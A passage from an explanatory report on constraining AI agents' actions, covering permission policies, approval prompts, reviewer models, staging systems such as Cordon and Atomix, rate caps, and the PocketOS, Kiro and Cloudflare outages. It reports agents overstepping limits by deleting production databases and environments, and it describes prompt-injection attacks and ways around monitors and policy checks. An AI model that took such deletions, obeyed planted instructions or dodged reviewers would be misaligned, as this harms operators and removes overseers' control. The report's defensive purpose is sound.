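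| Updates on, every expansion refused | Slightly below 1.0% |
| A person reviews the first policy and every expansion | 0% |

The first policy achieves most of the reduction because the model writes it before reading anything an attacker could have tampered with. The zero in the last row depends on a security-conscious reviewer who never grants unrestricted payments and rejects malicious addresses, so it doesn't measure how often people make those decisions.

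Only 6 per cent of policy updates on AgentDojo were expansions that needed approval. This doesn't show how many approval requests each task produced. Shi and colleagues had allowed non-sensitive, read-only tools in advance, which probably kept the figure down.

On ASB, most remaining failures involved attack tools with names and descriptions very similar to those of legitimate tools. When people who knew which tools to trust wrote the rules, no attacks succeeded.

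The benefit of Progent also depends on the model. AgentDojo attacks on Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded 6.8 per cent of the time without Progent and 0.5 per cent with it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports tests of newer models on different attacks, which the company commissioned from Trajectory Labs. Those attacks succeeded an average of 0.09 per cent of the time against Anthropic's latest models without extra safeguards, and 19.03 per cent of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with full access. If a model already resists planted instructions well, Progent has less room to lower the attack success rate.

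AgentDojo and ASB measure attacks through planted instructions, not an agent's own mistakes. A policy written for PocketOS's task in the test environment might not have allowed volume deletion, which would have prevented the incident, but these tests don't measure how often that would work. If the request is ambiguous, as "delete the duplicate volume" would have been, the policy will be too.

An operator could test for such mistakes with the method in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), which adapts AgentDojo so that the simulated agent itself starts actions beyond the user's request.

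### Labels on tools and data

Progent checks a call's tool and arguments against its rules, regardless of where the agent got the idea to make the call. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, January 2026) describes SEAgent, a framework that also takes the source into account. SEAgent adapts mandatory access control, in which a central policy based on labels applies to every program, whatever the program's owner would prefer.

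SEAgent labels each tool by what it acts on; whether it reads, writes or executes; how sensitive the operation is; and whether its output is private and whether it is trustworthy. It also labels agents and databases, and it records the path information takes between components during a task. One of its policies blocks any write of moderate or high sensitivity if unfiltered outside content appears earlier on that path.

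Checking the whole path of calls can stop a confused deputy that a check on a single call would miss. In one example, a user installs a web search agent from an unverified source, and its hidden instructions make it ask a trusted smart-lock agent to open the front door. The lock agent has permission to open the door, but SEAgent blocks the request because the path to the lock begins with an unverified agent.

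A policy in SEAgent can deny a call, allow it or ask the user. If no policy matches, SEAgent allows the call, so a forgotten rule can let through a call that Progent would refuse. When prompted, the user can also choose to always allow that pattern, and this permanent exception makes the controls less mandatory.

SEAgent reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.14 per cent to zero. It also stopped every attack in an extended version of InjecAgent, another benchmark of planted instructions. Ji and colleagues demonstrated the smart-lock defense only as a case study. They measured SEAgent's effect on ordinary tasks with a third benchmark, API-Bank.

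| Tools needed | Correct tool calls, unprotected agent | Correct tool calls, SEAgent | Harmless tasks SEAgent flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 70.33% | 74.73% | 0% |
| Two | 79.27% | 71.34% | 0% |
| Three or more | 63.43% | 67.91% | 5.13% |

In a separate run with SEAgent's memory component switched on, accuracy on two-tool tasks was 50.00 per cent, compared with 74.39 per cent for the unprotected agent.

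The only two false alarms came when an agent consulted Wikipedia and then tried to record health data or book an appointment. Ji and colleagues suggest labeling Wikipedia as trusted. That would end the false alarms, but anyone can edit Wikipedia, so it would also allow the kind of attack the rule was meant to block.

The perfect security score and the modest drawback come from different benchmarks. This matters because a rule against writes that follow untrusted content could block the task itself, as in Progent's example, where the user wants the agent to act on the contents of an email.

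SEAgent also assumes that agents exceed their task only when outside input prompts them to. The PocketOS deletion is a counterexample, and so are the ToolPrivBench agents that chose administrator tools after a temporary error.

Wrong arguments to the right tool can be hard to catch. Ji and colleagues attacked CaMeL, a system that fixes the sequence of tool calls before the agent reads untrusted data. In one example, a homeowner asks the agent to give his daughter access to the front door, using the ID in a recent message. An attacker adds text to the message that replaces her ID with his own. The agent calls the tools the owner intended, in the right order, but gives the attacker access. To prevent this, the check would need to get the daughter's ID from a source the attacker can't change, such as a list of household members.

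### Shell commands and screens

Rules are easier to write for a refund tool, which has a few arguments with clear meanings, than for a terminal tool. A terminal tool's only argument is the command, and many different commands can have the same effect. A rule that blocks `rm -rf` will miss `find . -delete`, which also removes files.

A list of permitted programs works better, unless it includes one that runs other code. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever the script contains. An agent that is allowed to edit a project's files can write the script in one call and run it in the next.

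Broad permissions of this kind are common. Anthropic found that by June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule to allow shell commands without a prompt. It reports that 5 per cent allowed any command and another 43 per cent allowed an interpreter such as Python or Node, which is nearly the same in practice.

Sometimes nobody can write the right rule beforehand. *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (Kim, Choi and Lee, 2025) describes a user who asks an agent to find a program's installation guide and follow it. The agent finds a fake guide and runs the attacker's command. The user authorized the agent to follow a guide but had no way to know which commands a genuine one would contain.

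Kim and colleagues separate reading untrusted text from taking actions. An agent with few rights processes that text, and an agent with more rights receives a reference to the result without seeing the text. This design reduced successful attacks to zero on two benchmarks. On AgentDojo, the share of tasks that agents finished securely rose from 27.84 to 55.67 per cent, so many tasks were still left unfinished.

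An operator can avoid much of the problem by replacing the terminal with narrow tools, such as one that runs the tests and one that restarts a named service. If the agent needs a terminal, limits on the machine's files, network access and credentials restrict it more reliably than rules about the text of commands.

Agents that operate a screen are even harder to check with rules, because their calls may consist of clicks at particular coordinates, and the same click can open an invoice or delete it, depending on what is displayed. Shi and colleagues exclude such agents from Progent's current scope. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) calls rules about clicks and keystrokes brittle and points to ceLLMate, which checks the web requests a browser sends.

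For example, a user may ask a browser agent to comment on issue 745 in GitLab. A check on the agent's web requests can allow a request that posts a comment on that issue and refuse a request that closes it, whichever button the agent clicked. But the website's developers have to explain what the requests mean, and the method doesn't cover a desktop program that changes local files.

### When to ask a person and what to show

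A call should go to a person for approval when rules can't settle it and it could do serious damage. The inventory of possible changes should identify most of these calls, which include large payments, messages to new outside recipients, changes to permissions, and deletions in production. Reads rarely need approval, nor do edits that version control can undo. Rules should block some calls outright, such as deleting the only backup, because a tired person might approve them if prompted.

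*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of developers' practices, recommends a similar division and suggests that agents confirm the goal and scope before starting. Anthropic's data gives some support for this. Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of its plans but only 3 per cent of its permission requests. Users seem to read the plans, though they may reject many because they prefer a different design.

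*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) describes how an agent can stay within its permissions and still do more than the user intended. Confirming the plan also addresses this problem.

An approval prompt should describe the effect of the call. For the PocketOS deletion, a useful prompt would have shown that the volume held the production database, that the task concerned the test environment, and that deletions through the API had no grace period. A prompt that showed only a command containing `volumeDelete` and a long identifier would have left those facts out. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends showing whether the user could recover from an action. For an edit, the approver also needs the old value, the new value and the number of records affected.

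The harness should look up these facts itself, because a summary written by the agent may repeat the mistake that led to the call.

Approval should apply only to the exact call the person saw. If an agent can edit a script after a person approves running it, the agent can run code nobody has read. The harness can prevent this by storing a hash of the script with the approval and checking that the script still matches it just before the run. If nobody answers the approval prompt, the harness should refuse the call.

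### Why people stop reading the prompts

When Anthropic introduced auto mode in March 2026, Claude Code by default asked users for approval before every file write and shell command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). By August, users were approving 97 per cent of prompts. This doesn't necessarily mean they were careless, because most of the commands were probably safe.

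An experiment Anthropic published in August is better evidence. A research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and, partway through, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

The decline suggests fatigue, but fatigue can't explain why about five in six testers missed the command early on. The testers had nothing of their own to lose in the test environment, so people may be more careful with their own systems. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it was promoting an automated alternative. Even so, an operator who plans to rely on approval prompts should assume that reviewers will miss many dangerous calls.

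*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without approval prompts. In 31, the prompt was uninformative, and some reports involved both problems. Users who switched prompts off were often avoiding hundreds of them per session.

Repeated approval is also a poor guide to what a person wants. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns that it may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to keep working. A harness that creates a permanent rule after several approvals could therefore keep allowing actions that the person approved without paying attention.

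Watching the agent work doesn't necessarily make up for this. *From Delegation to Action Approval* found that developers who watch an agent's output and interrupt it when needed review its approval requests less closely. Only 20 per cent of developers logged or audited what their agents did, so many would have little to examine afterwards.

An operator can measure reviewers' attention by occasionally inserting a dangerous-looking request that the harness will never carry out. If reviewers approve it, the operator can reduce the number of approval prompts, improve the information in them or move the decision to someone else.

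### Using a model as the approver

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an alternative to frequent prompts, in which a second model reviews tool calls. Claude Code lets through reads and edits inside the project, then sends most other calls to the reviewing model. When auto mode starts, Claude Code suspends allow rules broad enough to permit arbitrary code, so commands covered by those rules can't bypass the review.

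The reviewing model sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations so the agent can't argue for its own action. It also withholds the results of tool calls, where planted instructions usually arrive. A quick first pass flags anything suspicious, and a slower second pass reconsiders it.

Unlike the tests of Progent and SEAgent, Anthropic's evaluation included agents that overstepped while trying to help. The system missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 per cent. The system also wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 ordinary calls by Anthropic employees.

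In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model recognized the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, a user might say "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the model might treat that as permission to overwrite the branch's history. The right answer depends on what the user meant, so a better description of the command wouldn't have solved this.

In the experiment with paid testers, auto mode blocked 89.0 per cent of the dangerous commands. People blocked six of the dangerous commands it allowed, so requiring both to approve would have raised the catch rate to only 89.6 per cent.

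Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious unrequested harm appeared in 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, and the sample included only flagged sessions, so the difference may partly reflect different users or tasks.

Auto mode became the default on several plans in August 2026. By 12 November, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, it was the built-in starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

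A reviewing model is still a probabilistic check. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that if such a check is right 99 per cent of the time, attackers can search for the 1 per cent of cases it gets wrong. Fixed rules should therefore block the calls an operator never wants, and the reviewing model should decide only on the rest.

Safety also depends on what the agent does after a refusal. Progent's standard error message tells the agent to try other tools or arguments, which is safe only if every alternative goes through the same check. Auto mode tells the agent to find a safer way and not to work around the block. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode stops the agent and asks the user.

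### The Kiro disruption

Many companies require a second engineer to approve changes to production. In February 2026, the Financial Times reported that engineers at AWS had made changes with Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, without that approval.

The Decoder summarizes the newspaper's account, which relied on four people familiar with the matter. In mid-December 2025, engineers let Kiro change a system used by customers. Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and a 13-hour interruption followed. In the newspaper's article, *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, employees said that Amazon gave its AI tools the same permissions as the people operating them. The engineers had not required a second person's approval, which would normally be needed.

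Amazon rejects the claim that AI caused the disruption. It blames user error in the form of a misconfigured role, and argues that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual action. It adds that the event affected one service in one of 39 regions, Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their AWS spending, and that no customer asked about it. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* quotes the company as calling the AI tools' involvement a "coincidence".

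The newspaper also reported a second incident involving another Amazon assistant. Amazon calls the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". It had earlier told the newspaper that the second incident did not affect a customer-facing AWS service. Both statements could be true if the incident was internal or happened elsewhere in Amazon, but Amazon doesn't explain this in its post.

In its post, Amazon doesn't deny that Kiro deleted the environment. The company told the newspaper that Kiro requests authorization before every action by default, and that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". This doesn't explain why the authorization requests didn't prevent the deletion. Someone may have approved it, or the engineer may have turned the requests off.

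Whoever was to blame, two safeguards were missing: a narrower role, which could have prevented the deletion, and a second reviewer, who could have questioned it. Amazon has since added "mandatory peer review for production access". If colleagues review each change, one of them could stop a similar deletion, provided the request makes clear that the agent will delete the environment. If they review only who gets access, an approved engineer's agent could still delete it.

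## Holding changes back until the whole task is checked

A reviewer who sees one call at a time can approve every step of a harmful task. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent investigating an outage. The agent reads the application logs, which contain an API key. It summarizes the failures, writes a note on how to fix them and prepares a Slack message for the engineers on call. Each step is normal for this job, but if the key ends up in the summary, the message exposes it to everyone in the channel. A filter that scans the message for secrets may miss the key if the agent has encoded or reworded that part.

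The shop's refund policy also checks each €32 refund separately, but a list of ten would show €320 going to the same customer. To get such a list, the operator has to stage the changes, which means preparing them in a form that people and software can inspect before they take effect. The changes become permanent or visible to others only at the commit.

### Ways to stage a change

Most of the systems an agent writes to already offer some form of staging.

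| Staged change | What a reviewer can see | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed code change | Every edited line and the test results | What the code will do with live data |
| Infrastructure plan | Each server, database or setting that the tool would create, change or delete | Effects on the programs that use them |
| Database transaction | The changed rows, including any that a cascading delete removes | Reactions that start after the commit |
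| Copy of the data | How programs behave with the new values | Changes to the live data since the copy |
| Outbox | The recipient and content of each message, or the amount of each payment | What the recipient will do next |

A database transaction groups several commands so that they all take effect or none do. The harness can open one, run the agent's update, count the affected rows and cancel everything if the agent meant to change one price and changed 1,200. This takes little effort, but the transaction may lock the rows it has changed, so other programs that need to change them have to wait. A transaction therefore works better with an automatic check that takes a second than with a review that takes an hour.

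For a longer review, the agent can work on a copy. Some databases offer branches, which *BranchBench* (2026) defines as isolated versions that can change independently while sharing as much unchanged data as possible. *Supporting Our AI Overlords* (2025) reports that at Neon, a database service, agents created 20 times as many branches as people did and rolled back changes 50 times as often. *BranchBench* found that even a simplified version of this workload pushed existing designs to their limits.

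Copying the database may not be enough to contain an agent's changes. *Agentic Data Environments* (Ang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a single web request that changes the database, starts background jobs, calls outside services and writes files. If the agent tests such a request on a branch of the database, the database changes stay in the branch, but the calls still go to the real outside services.

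An outbox handles those calls by storing each outgoing message or payment as a record, which a separate program sends after the commit. If the shop's price emails had gone through an outbox, a reviewer could have seen that a single price edit was about to send 6,000 emails. Card payments often have a similar stage built in, where the shop first reserves the money and later collects it.

### A one-word edit that deletes a database

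Suppose a security scan reports that the shop's order database is unencrypted. The agent responds by changing one word in a configuration file for Terraform, a widely used tool for managing cloud resources:

```
- storage_encrypted = false
+ storage_encrypted = true
```

A reviewer who saw only this code change would probably approve it. The harness then asks Terraform for a plan. Terraform compares the file with the resources that exist and lists what it would do, shortened here:

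```
# aws_db_instance.orders must be replaced
-/+ resource "aws_db_instance" "orders" {
    ~ storage_encrypted = false -> true  # forces replacement
  }

Plan: 1 to add, 0 to change, 1 to destroy.
```

AWS can't encrypt an existing database of this type in place, so Terraform would delete it and create an empty one. The safe way is to make an encrypted copy, check it and switch the shop to it.

The last line of the plan would look the same if Terraform were about to delete an unused test server, so the harness should read the whole plan and reject any plan that deletes a live database. Terraform has a setting that makes such plans fail, but the agent can edit the configuration files that contain it, so the operator also needs a check outside those files.

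A plan helps only if the agent has to use it. The PocketOS agent sent its deletion straight to Railway's API, so a planning tool would not have shown it. Staging therefore depends on narrow credentials and gateways that block direct access.

### How Cordon stages a whole task

Cordon, a system published in June 2026, combines several kinds of staging. It sits between the agent and its tools and treats the whole task as one transaction, even if the task takes many calls.

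In the prepare phase, the agent works normally, but Cordon redirects its writes. File edits and deletions go into a shadow copy of the working folder. The agent sees its own edits when it reads a file again, while everyone else still sees the original. Messages and other external effects go into an outbox. Cordon also gives each tool result an identifier and records which earlier results led to it. In the outage example, this produces the chain

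log → summary → Slack message

In the validate phase, Cordon checks the accumulated changes together. One rule forbids any path from a secret to a destination not permitted to receive it, so Cordon can stop the Slack message even if the key is no longer recognizable in the text. Another rule prevents untrusted content from justifying a sensitive local change without further validation. SEAgent also tracks the path of information, but Cordon can wait to decide until it has the complete set of effects.

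Chen and colleagues state the condition for committing a transaction *T* as

commit(*T*) ⇒ valid(*T*, *C*) ∧ staged(*E*) ∧ recoverable(*W*, *D*)

Here *C* is the user's current intent, the agent's authority and the operator's policy. *E* is the set of external effects, and *W* and *D* are the local writes and deletions. A transaction can commit only if it satisfies *C*, no external effect has left the outbox, and Cordon can still restore the local files.

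If the transaction passes, Cordon moves the shadow copy's changes into the real folder and releases the messages in the outbox. If it fails, Cordon discards the changes and cancels the messages. It can also hold an action for a person to approve. If Cordon crashes during release, it doesn't resend a message that may already have gone out unless it has evidence that the first attempt failed.

The record of origins may be the hardest part to get right, because a language model can draw on anything it has read. Cordon could link the log to every message the agent writes after reading it, but that would hold up many harmless ones, such as a message to a customer about something else. Linking only obvious reuse could miss a key that the agent had paraphrased.

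*Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which presents a competing system, rates Cordon's coverage of both local and remote state as partial and points out that Cordon doesn't cover running programs. This matters because restoring a file doesn't reset a program that has already read it. Cordon's developers, Chen and colleagues, limit their guarantees to operations that pass through Cordon and have effects it can observe.

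### Tests of Cordon

Chen and colleagues built 45 risky workflows by combining nine categories of existing defense with five kinds of harm, including writes to sensitive files, leaks of secrets and mass deletions. With no protection, the agent committed the harmful effect in all 45. Adapters modeled on the existing defenses stopped 14, detected five only after the commit and missed 26. Cordon intercepted all 45 before the commit.

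Two of the cases show what staging adds. In one, an agent handling a checkout problem runs a routine-looking helper command from a setup note. The command adds data to a configuration file for SSH, the standard program for logging in to remote machines. In the other, a cleanup command stays inside the folder where the agent may work but deletes far more files than policy allows. Both commands look acceptable, and the danger shows only in the list of files they would change.

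The score of 45 out of 45 is weaker evidence than it looks because Chen and colleagues wrote the workflows, the adapters and Cordon, and chose harms that Cordon's rules cover. They also appear to have tested each adapter on only the five workflows in its own category, so the figure of 14 is a total for nine defenses working separately. A company that used several together might stop more.

An independent test would need workflows written by people who hadn't seen Cordon's rules, and commercial defenses set up by people who know those products well. It would also need attackers who understand how Cordon tracks information, and harmless workflows that resemble the harmful ones. Without these harmless workflows, a system that blocked everything would also score 45 out of 45. Chen and colleagues do report results on ordinary tasks from two public benchmarks. Success rose from 87.5 to 90.0 per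 cent on one, within normal variation, and stayed at 100 per cent on the other. That is good evidence that Cordon doesn't block everything, but task success doesn't measure how often a person would have to approve a harmless action.

Chen and colleagues tested rollback separately, using five scripted failures over 15 trials. In each trial, a bad step ran, the system reversed it, and a further check showed whether the task could continue. They compared Cordon with the usual Git commands.

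| Method | Median time to roll back | Median total recovery time | File differences left (median) | Trials that could continue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cordon | 4.17 ms | 178.95 ms | 0 | 15 of 15 |
| Git restore | 10.99 ms | 100.12 ms | 73 | 0 of 15 |
| Git reset | 12.27 ms | 100.38 ms | 73 | 0 of 15 |
| Git reset and clean | 21.74 ms | 111.47 ms | 0 | 12 of 15 |

Git's restore and reset commands left behind new files that Git wasn't tracking. Adding the clean command removed them in most tasks, but Git still failed to restore changed file permissions. Cordon's total recovery time was less than a tenth of a second longer, which hardly matters if the task can then continue.

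The 45 workflows took an average of 25.55 seconds without Cordon. With it, they took 31.35 seconds when the test setup approved every request and 23.64 seconds when it rejected them. Excluding the wait for approval, Cordon cut the average time by 24.6 to 27.9 per cent. These figures imply that approval took only about 12 or 13 seconds per workflow. A busy reviewer could take much longer.

Chen and colleagues attribute the savings to stopping risky runs early. This can't be the whole explanation, because the agent made fewer model calls when every request was approved (119) than when requests were rejected (125). Without Cordon, it made 162. Since all of these workflows were risky, the savings may not carry over to ordinary work.

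### POLAR

*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, October 2026) also checks proposed calls before they run, but it checks only whether the agent could undo them. It relies on a list, written by a person, of which tools reverse or compensate for which others. It doesn't run the calls on a copy or simulate their results.

POLAR takes the proposed calls in reverse order and looks for a way to undo each one, given the current data. An exact reversal usually scores close to 1. A partial one loses points for what it can't recover, such as a cancellation fee. A call that uses up something irreplaceable or sends something outside the system scores 0. The whole sequence gets the score of its weakest step:

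*φ*(*π*) = min *φ*(*u*) over every step *u* in the undo sequence *π*

If three steps score 0.99, 0.855 and 0, the sequence scores 0. In the main tests, POLAR refused any sequence that scored below 0.80 or could not be fully undone.

Kang and colleagues tested it with six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecom company. They measured mean task reward, where 1 means full marks on every task. These are the results for two of the models.

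| Model and type of task | No protection | POLAR |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, airline | 0.351 | 0.462 |
| Qwen3-8B, retail | 0.213 | 0.113 |
| Qwen3-8B, telecom | 0.030 | 0.068 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, airline | 0.527 | 0.453 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, retail | 0.455 | 0.213 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, telecom | 0.093 | 0.113 |

Reward rose in eight of the 18 combinations of model and task type. The gains were largest for weaker models on airline tasks. Retail results often got worse, probably because POLAR refused legitimate requests for returns and exchanges.

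Even the airline gains may have little to do with finding a way to undo each call. When Kang and colleagues removed all the usable undo rules for airline tasks in a separate test, POLAR refused nearly every change, and reward rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full version. They acknowledge that they haven't shown an advantage over simply refusing changes, and that reward doesn't measure prevented harm.

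POLAR would treat a Slack message the same way whether or not it contained the API key, because nobody can reliably take back a sent message. Cordon is at least designed to distinguish the two cases. An undo sequence could still be useful in an approval request, where the reviewer could see what recovery would involve.

### When the data changes before the commit

Staging lengthens the delay between reading data and acting on it, and a delay of this kind contributed to the AWS outage. By the time a manager approves a staged order for 200 coffee machines, the shop may already have restocked.

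Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, found that 56 of 66 multi-step agent tasks could go wrong if data changed between a check and the action based on it. They tried rewriting the user's request, monitoring for risky pairs of calls and fusing such pairs into one. Together, these measures cut the average gap between the two calls from 1.77 to 0.08 seconds, but reduced the share of runs with the flaw only from 12 to 8 per cent. The review *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports the same problem in ten open-source browser agents, where a web page can change after the agent has planned its click. Human review makes the gap far longer, and fusing two calls can't shorten that delay.

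The system therefore has to check again when a transaction commits. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that records what each transaction has read and cancels the transaction if an earlier one has since changed that data. When four simulated agents competed to cancel or modify the same order, locking the order only during each call let through an average of 4.91 conflicts per run, almost as many as with no protection. Atomix let through none in 100 runs. However, a canceled transaction has to start again, and a person may have to review the new version.

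Terraform can save a plan and apply exactly that plan later. The apply fails if Terraform's own record of the resources has changed since the plan was saved, but Terraform can miss a change that someone made directly in the cloud console.

Code edits can go stale too. In *Look Before You Leap*, Althoubi (2026) tested 640 edits in different formats. When the file shifted by one line, edits that identified their target by line number corrupted 99.1 per cent of files without raising an error. Edits that quoted the surrounding text failed cleanly when they didn't match, so the agent could try again. Operators who stage edits for later review should use a format that quotes the surrounding text.

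### When the agent needs a real response

Some tasks can't continue while a call is waiting in an outbox. If an agent has to book a hotel and then put the confirmation number in a visa application, it needs the hotel's real response first.

Atomix treats calls differently depending on whether they can be undone. In one example, an agent reserves a flight, a hotel and a car, then emails the traveler. The reservations go through immediately and return real confirmations, but Atomix holds the email and reports it to the agent as queued. If the flight booking fails, Atomix cancels the other reservations and discards the email.

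Mohammadi and colleagues tested this with 500 emails that should not have been sent because the task had failed or been canceled. Atomix released none of them, and it delivered all 500 valid emails in a matching test. A system that relied only on undoing actions afterwards let 400 of the invalid emails through. But when the researchers deliberately mislabeled the emails as reversible, Atomix released 300 of the 500, so its protection depends on whether the tools are classified correctly.

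Even a reasonable label can mislead. An operator might label a price edit as reversible because the old price is easy to restore. Atomix would then let the edit through before the commit, and the price emails could go out within minutes.

Operators can also split the task at the point where the agent needs a real response to continue. The agent prepares everything up to that point, a person or a rule approves it, and the agent continues with the response. This keeps each wait short, but the first part is already permanent if the second part turns out to be harmful.

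### When there is too much to review

One request to approve a whole task can replace dozens of prompts, which should reduce approval fatigue. But if the request lists 400 file edits, 30 database changes and 12 messages, a reviewer may skim it as quickly as they would the separate prompts. A harmful change is easy to miss in a long list, whether an attacker put it there or the agent made it by mistake.

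The harness can make the list of changes easier to check by comparing it with the task. If the user asked for a new phone number on one order, any change outside that order should be listed first. Deletions, payments and new recipients should come next, with a total for each. If 380 edits rename the same function, the harness can group them and show one example, as long as ordinary software has confirmed that they are identical.

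Mohammadi and colleagues recommend making each transaction the smallest group of effects that must take place together, which is usually more than one call but less than a long task. For example, a flight and hotel for the same trip belong in one transaction, and an unrelated trip belongs in another. Smaller groups are easier to review, and one bad change doesn't block unrelated work. But if an operator splits the work too finely, approval goes back to one call at a time, and the reviewer may again see the Slack message without the log it came from.

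Even a well-chosen group of effects can fail partway through its release. If a transaction contains an email to a customer and a payment to a supplier, the email may go out before the payment fails. Atomix retries, then stops and records what went out and what failed. Mohammadi and colleagues point out that software above the tools can't prevent this unless the outside services support a shared commit, and most email servers and web APIs don't. The operator can limit the damage by releasing the payment before the email that announces it.

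## Limiting the volume of changes and stopping an agent

An agent can repeat a wrong change thousands of times before anyone notices, even if each change passes every check. Suppose an agent edits customer records at 20 writes a second. If staff take five minutes to notice the errors and two more to stop the agent, it changes 8,400 records in those 420 seconds. If the gateway allows only 500 writes per task, it cuts the agent off after 25 seconds, with no more than 500 records changed.

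For an agent that makes *r* writes a second under a cap of *C*, the number of wrong records is at most

min(*C*, *r* × (*t*detect + *t*stop))

An operator can shorten the two delays with better alarms and practice, but only the cap holds when nobody is watching.

### Caps on records, money, time and calls

The gateway should do the counting, because an agent can lose track of its own total. Each kind of cap catches something different.

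| Cap | What it contains | What stays under it |
|---|---|---|
| 500 records per task | A loop that rewrites the whole catalog | Deleting one record that thousands of others depend on |
| €1,000 in refunds per day | The same planted complaint sent from 50 accounts | One wrongful refund of €900 |
| 15 minutes of running time | An agent that keeps inventing new repairs | A deletion that takes nine seconds |
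| 200 tool calls per task | Endless retries, and the bill for them | One command that changes 50,000 rows |

The last two caps limit the damage when an agent makes one wrong decision and then builds on it. Sudhakavya Bodapati Venkata, an engineer at Starkey Hearing, describes this risk in TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026).

A rate limit is weaker than a cap on the total. Slowing the agent to one write a second cuts the seven-minute loss from 8,400 records to 420, but an agent that runs unnoticed for eight hours overnight still makes 28,800 writes. Writes can also accumulate under a per-task cap if a schedule starts a new task every hour, since 24 tasks of 500 writes add up to 12,000 a day. The operator therefore also needs a daily cap, which sub-agents have to share.

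Past logs are the best guide for setting a cap. If a supplier's price file usually changes between 120 and 350 products, a cap of 500 allows for busier days. A cap of 360 would stop legitimate work every few weeks, and someone would soon raise it to 10,000 to avoid the interruptions.

No cap in the table would have stopped the PocketOS deletion, which took one call, removed one volume, moved no money and was over in seconds. Caps limit repeated actions, so to guard against a single catastrophic one, the operator has to withhold the permission, require approval or delay the effect.

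### Gradual release

When an agent has to change 30,000 records, it can change 300 first and wait while someone checks them. If the change breaks 1 per cent of records at random, the chance that 300 checked records include at least one broken one is

1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95%

On average, three records are broken at that point, compared with 300 if the agent had changed every record. Someone would have to check about 3,000 records to have the same chance of finding a rarer fault that affects one record in 1,000.

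The calculation assumes that the sample is random and that the person checking it can recognize a broken record. If the change damages only Irish addresses and the agent works through customers alphabetically by country, the first 300 customers may all be in Austria, and their records will look fine.

Some faults take longer to appear than the operator is willing to wait. A wrong tax setting may have no visible effect until the monthly invoices go out. Google's region-by-region rollout in 2025 failed to reveal a fault for a similar reason. If the change sends emails, customers in the first group receive them even if the check reveals a fault.

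### Cloudflare's outage of November 2025

Cloudflare's network sits between websites and their visitors, speeding up traffic and blocking attacks. On 18 November 2025, a faulty file reached every machine in that network within minutes and caused an outage. Cloudflare (2025) traces the outage to a change in database permissions. No AI agent was involved.

Cloudflare scores each web request for the likelihood that a bot sent it. The scoring model needs a file listing the traits it should examine, and a database query produces a new version every five minutes so that Cloudflare can keep up with attackers. The permissions change let the query see a second set of tables, so it began to return duplicate entries. The file normally listed about 60 traits, and the software that read it could hold 200. The faulty version exceeded that limit. (Cloudflare writes that the file doubled in size, but going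 from about 60 traits to more than 200 is more than a tripling.)

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:05 | Engineers deploy the permissions change |
| 11:28 | Customers' traffic shows the first errors |
| 11:31 | An automated test detects a problem |
| 13:05 | Engineers bypass the failing software for two services, which reduces the damage |
| 14:24 | Engineers stop the creation and distribution of new files |
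| 14:30 | An earlier, working file is in place and most traffic flows again |
| 17:06 | All services work normally |

Detection took three minutes, but nobody stopped the bad files for almost three more hours. Engineers were releasing the permissions change gradually across the database, and only the updated parts produced faulty files. The network therefore failed, recovered and failed again, depending on which part had run the query. The engineers suspected an attack, especially because Cloudflare's status page, which runs elsewhere, happened to go down at the same time.

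Releasing the permissions change gradually gave no protection because each file went to the whole network at once. The gradual release also made the cause harder to find.

The limit of 200 traits was sensible, but Cloudflare's traffic software handled reaching it badly. The newer version crashed instead of rejecting the file. The older version kept running but gave every request a bot score of zero, so customers who used the score to block bots also blocked real visitors.

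Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) explains that the company already released new software in stages. Employees received each version first, followed by a growing share of customers, and the system automatically reverted the release if it detected a problem. Configuration changes skipped this process and reached 90 per cent of servers within seconds. Another instant change caused a second outage on 5 December, which affected 28 per cent of the applications behind the network for about 25 minutes.

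By May 2026, Cloudflare had extended staged release to most configuration changes. Its software now rejects a file it can't read and keeps using the last good one. The company believes the November fault would now affect only a small percentage of traffic before the system reversed it. That is plausible for a file that causes immediate crashes. A file that produced wrong bot scores without causing a crash could still get through unless someone was monitoring the scores.

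### Dividing a service into cells

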